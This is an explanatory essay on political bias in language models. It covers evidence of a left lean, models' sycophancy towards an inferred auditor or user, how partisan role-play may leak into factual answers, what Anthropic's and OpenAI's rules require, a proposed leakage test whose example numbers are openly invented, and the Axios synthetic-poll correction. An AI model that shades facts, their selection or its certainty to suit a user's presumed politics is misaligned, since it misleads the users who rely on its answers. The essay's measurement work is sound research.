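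Later work also suggests that models lean left. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that ChatGPT's answers to an account with no stated views were most like its answers to left-leaning users. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies and concludes that most leading models lean left on highly polarised topics, some mildly and some strongly, although a few studies found that the direction varies by topic.

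A model's default answers may partly reflect a guess about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models chose the more Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked which one an unidentified asker would prefer. If that guess shapes the default answers, a survey of a model's politics may measure sycophancy towards a researcher presumed to be liberal.

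Telling the models that the asker was a student, a retiree or an ordinary American barely changed their answers to 30 highly partisan questions. The largest shift was 0.035 to the right, compared with 0.47 when the asker was described as conservative. Either the models treat all these askers as fairly liberal, or their answers lean slightly left whoever is asking.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions. On factual questions, a model isn't necessarily biased if its answers resemble one party's. A model that answers correctly will agree with most Democrats about the cause of global warming and with most strong Republicans about unemployment under Reagan.

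A factual lean would instead show up in the model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 200 factual questions and gets 30 wrong. If 15 errors favor each party, it has no lean. If 22 favor Democrats and 8 favor Republicans, it has a Democratic lean of 7 percentage points, on the measure that Prior and colleagues used for people. The questions would need to include many facts unfavorable to each party. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach, using economic cause-and-effect claims for which published research has established the direction of the effect. It points out that the usual political tests show which positions a model endorses, but not whether its political leanings distort its reasoning about checkable claims.

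The lean may also have mixed causes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the training text contains more liberal writing and that it reflects an expert consensus that often matches progressive views. Agreement among climate scientists is good evidence about warming, but academic agreement about the death penalty is much weaker evidence of who is right, because much of that dispute is about values.

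Training a model to be truthful could also give it a political lean that the facts don't support. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, which found that optimising for truthfulness made larger models lean further left. The kind of spread that Graham and colleagues found might explain this. If a model associates the true statements in its training with liberal authors, it may also pick up those authors' opinions on questions that facts can't settle.

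## How can leakage be tested, and what do developers' rules require?

OpenAI and Anthropic let their models give false answers in a role a user has requested, but want accurate answers the rest of the time. Neither company seems to have published a test of whether its models give Democrats and Republicans the same facts. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by asking a model the same factual questions with no persona, in a partisan role, when the user states a party, and after the role-play has ended.

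### When is a false answer a lie?

A sincere assertion is a claim that a speaker presents as true on their own behalf. A performed assertion is one that speaker and listener both understand to be part of something else, such as a play or a debating exercise. An actor whose character complains that unemployment has risen isn't lying to the audience, even if unemployment has fallen. The same is true of a chatbot that plays a Democrat at a user's request. This distinction applies whether or not models have beliefs, because it depends on how the user can reasonably interpret the answer.

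It is sometimes unclear whether a user wants the model to play a role. "As a Democrat, what happened to unemployment under Reagan?" could be a request for role-play or a question from a Democrat. If the model plays the role and says unemployment rose, a user who only wanted information will probably believe it. A conversation can also switch from role-play to sincere discussion in one message. If the user asks whether the character was right, the model should answer sincerely.

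### What the companies ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude. It generally ranks ethical behaviour, including honesty, above helpfulness. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to "performative assertions" such as those Claude makes when playing devil's advocate or another character, as the blogger Mowshowitz explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed, but also to state clear facts plainly even when one side dislikes them.

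Askell and colleagues also write that, in Anthropic's experience, training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. Training a model on thousands of partisan role-plays might therefore also change its answers outside role-play, much as training on slanted economics answers changed GPT-4.1's views on other subjects.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior. Under the current version, dated 29 October 2026, a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise be objective, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that a model shouldn't adopt a viewpoint by guessing the user's preferences. These rules are incompatible with leakage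 through the user's identity, such as giving a Republican answer about inflation because the user mentioned voting Republican.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should distinguish what a user has said from what they have inferred, and shouldn't use a detail merely because it is available. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. Researchers can test this on factual questions by asking them with and without the personal details.

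Under OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025), models should answer factual questions from reliable evidence but play a requested role without imposing an objective point of view on it. The document also forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. In one example about fairness, a model should give identical proofs the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. By the same reasoning, it would give the same unemployment figure for a Democrat and a Republican.

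Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override what OpenAI calls user-level principles. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules about objectivity and not lying among these principles in an earlier version. Asking a model to play a partisan would be one way to override them.

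These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### What the companies' tests measure

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. An AI grader checked the answers for bias, such as expressing a political opinion as the model's own, amplifying the user's slant, or covering only one side. The news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* describes the problem as closer to sycophancy than to bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer ones that match their own politics.

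The following month, Anthropic published a test that gives models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and compares how they handle the two. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a broader set of OpenAI tests that measure how well models follow the Spec, which covers honesty and factual accuracy, among other things.

None of these tests seems to check that facts stay the same across users. OpenAI's political test comes closest because it varies the slant of the question, but its grader looks for bias within each answer rather than comparing facts across answers. A model could give one unemployment rate to a liberal-sounding user and another to a conservative-sounding one, both in an even tone, and the grader might not flag either answer.

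### A test with four conditions

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether partisanship leaks into a model's answer to "What was the US unemployment rate in 1988?" The correct answer is 5.5%. The researcher asks the question in four conditions, starting a new conversation each time with memory off.

The researcher gives the model only the question, with no persona, to check whether the model can answer correctly. In two separate conversations, the researcher tells the model to answer as a typical Democrat in one and as a typical Republican in the other.

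When the user states a party, the message begins "I'm a Democrat" or "I'm a Republican" and continues with the same question. The researcher should also try opening with an irrelevant detail, such as having just moved house, in case any personal information changes the answer.

Researchers can test for leakage after a role-play ends by having the model play a Democrat or a Republican for several messages, then telling it that the role-play is over and asking about unemployment. The role-play should cover other subjects, so that the model can't just repeat its character's figure. Repeating the test with a non-political role, such as a ship's captain, would show how much any earlier role affects the answer.

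The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Democratic version | Republican version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 5.5% | 5.5% | none |
| In role | 6.4% | 4.9% | 1.5 points |
| User states a party | 5.6% | 5.5% | 0.1 points |
| After the role has ended | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.3 points |

One way to summarise them is to divide the gap outside the role by the gap inside it:

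leakage = gap outside the role / gap in the role

This ratio is an illustrative measure of leakage, not an established statistic. Both gaps are the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, so a negative ratio would mean that the gap outside the role runs in the opposite direction from the gap inside it. In the table, leakage is 0.1 / 1.5, or about 7%, when the user states a party, and 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%, after the role has ended.

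The 7% means nothing if identical prompts also produce answers that differ by 0.1 points. This is the same problem as the noise floor in the Princeton audit, and the remedy is to repeat every prompt. If single answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then two averages of n answers will typically differ by chance by about

0.5 × √(2/n)

With 50 repeats per prompt, the random error in the gap is 0.1 points, as large as the supposed leakage. With 800 repeats it falls to 0.025, and a gap of 0.1 would be hard to explain by chance. The gap of 0.3 after the role would already stand out with 50 repeats.

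The researcher needs a large, politically balanced set of questions, because repeating one question many times doesn't show what happens on others. The gaps can be put on a common scale by expressing them as percentages of the true value, as in the partisan-bias formula of Chuang and colleagues. It is best to average the gaps across questions before dividing the gap outside the role by the gap in it. Otherwise, a question with a gap of 0.02 points in the role and 0.1 outside it would have a leakage of 500% and dominate the result.

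The ratio also does not show how large the gaps are. A model with a gap of 3 points in the role and 0.3 outside it has a leakage of 10%. A model with gaps of 0.4 and 0.2 has a leakage of 50%, although its answers to ordinary users differ less. Researchers should therefore publish both gaps as well as the ratio.

They should publish the averages too, because comparing them with the default answer shows which role changed the later answer. In the table, the Democratic role raised that answer by 0.3 points and the Republican role didn't change it. If both roles had raised it to 6.0%, the gap would be zero, but the model would still be giving users a wrong figure.

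### Numbers, selection and certainty

To detect differences in the selection of facts, researchers can ask an open question, such as how the economy did under Reagan, and compare the answers with a list of true facts that they have drawn up in advance. Half the facts should reflect well on Republicans and half on Democrats. If an answer includes r facts of the Republican-friendly kind and d of the Democratic-friendly kind, its selection score could be

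(r − d) / (r + d)

An answer that gives a Republican four Republican-friendly facts and one Democratic-friendly fact scores 0.6. An answer that gives a Democrat the reverse mix scores −0.6, so the gap is 1.2 out of a possible 2.

A model can give Democrats and Republicans the same facts and figures but with different certainty. For example, its answer might be that unemployment "fell to 5.5%" for a Republican and "reportedly fell to 5.5%" for a Democrat. Researchers can test for this by asking the model how likely it is that unemployment fell between 1980 and 1988. If it answers 99% for Republicans and 85% for Democrats, comparing only the unemployment figures would miss that 14-point gap. A model may also give both parties the same probability but hedge differently in its prose, so researchers should also have judges rate the wording without knowing the user's party.

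The three scores shouldn't be added together. Adding them would require deciding how many percentage points of error in an unemployment figure equal one missing fact, and a perfect score on numbers could hide a big change in which facts the model mentions. Separate scores also help identify a remedy, since showing the model official statistics might correct a wrong figure but wouldn't make it mention the 1982 recession.

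### Labels, corrections and refusals

Labelling simulated answers takes researchers little effort if their software adds the label after the model has answered. The words "simulated Democrat" then never enter the conversation and can't affect the next answer. If the model has to write the label itself, the reminder may make it drop the role. Labels help readers recognise that an assertion was performed, but they don't reduce leakage.

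A developer could instead have the model add a correction when the role ends, for example that unemployment fell under Reagan. This seems worthwhile in a chatbot, because users may remember the character's claim, and the correct fact stays in the conversation. No published experiment seems to have measured whether this reduces leakage. The correction would probably help more with the unemployment claim than with the rest of what the model says about the 1980s.

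Corrections can distort a simulated survey. If the first of 20 questions is about unemployment and the model corrects its answer, the true rate is still in the conversation when it answers a later question about wages, as is a reminder that its character gets things wrong. The simulated gap may then shrink as the survey goes on. Researchers can save the corrections for the end, or ask each question in a new conversation, which loses the character's earlier answers. A correction can also be wrong. A model whose training text ends during a rise in crime might "correct" a persona who rightly says that crime has since fallen.

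Refusing the role hurts researchers more than the other remedies do, because models are unlikely to refuse at random. Suppose 40 out of 100 synthetic Republicans would answer a question wrongly, and the model refuses to give half of those wrong answers but none of the right ones. Of the 80 answers that remain, 20 are wrong, so the error rate appears to be 25% instead of 40%. If the model refuses more often for one party than for the other, the simulated gap changes as well. Refusals also wouldn't protect a user who mentions a party and asks a question without asking for role-play, since there is no role to refuse.

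For research, it makes most sense to let the model play the role fully, label the answers outside the conversation, and never reuse that conversation. But this relies on other people keeping the label when they quote the results.

### The Axios correction

In March 2026, the US news site Axios reported the findings of a maternal health poll commissioned by Heartland Forward. All the respondents were AI simulations created by Aaru, a start-up that builds its agents from data such as credit card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records, according to Fortune (2026). Axios later added an editor's note that the story had been "updated to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm" (quoted in Tangermann, *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*).

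The label was already hard to find in the original document. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) attributes its percentages to "Americans" and "respondents". It reports that nearly 60% of respondents said they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, although simulated people have no such experiences. A note at the end explains that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals", but never mentions AI. It also describes the approach as free of bias, but the evidence on other synthetic samples gives little reason to believe this.

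According to one of the document's main findings, fewer than half of Americans (43.6%) understand that the United States has a higher maternal mortality rate than comparable countries. Anyone reading that would assume real people had answered, but the answers were simulated. Labeling each answer as simulated wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because journalists quote percentages and rarely see individual answers. The word "simulated" has to be in the same sentence as the number, as in "43.6% of simulated respondents".

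The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne responded by excluding all polls with AI-generated respondents from its averages. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) accepts that simulations are useful for many purposes, but argues that generating 50,000 synthetic respondents instead of 500 adds no information about what the public thinks. It also warns of a feedback loop in which simulations are based on polls that are themselves simulated. The same could happen with partisan gaps. If a simulation exaggerates the gap on unemployment and someone publishes the result without saying it was simulated, a later model may learn from it as if it were a survey of real Democrats and Republicans.
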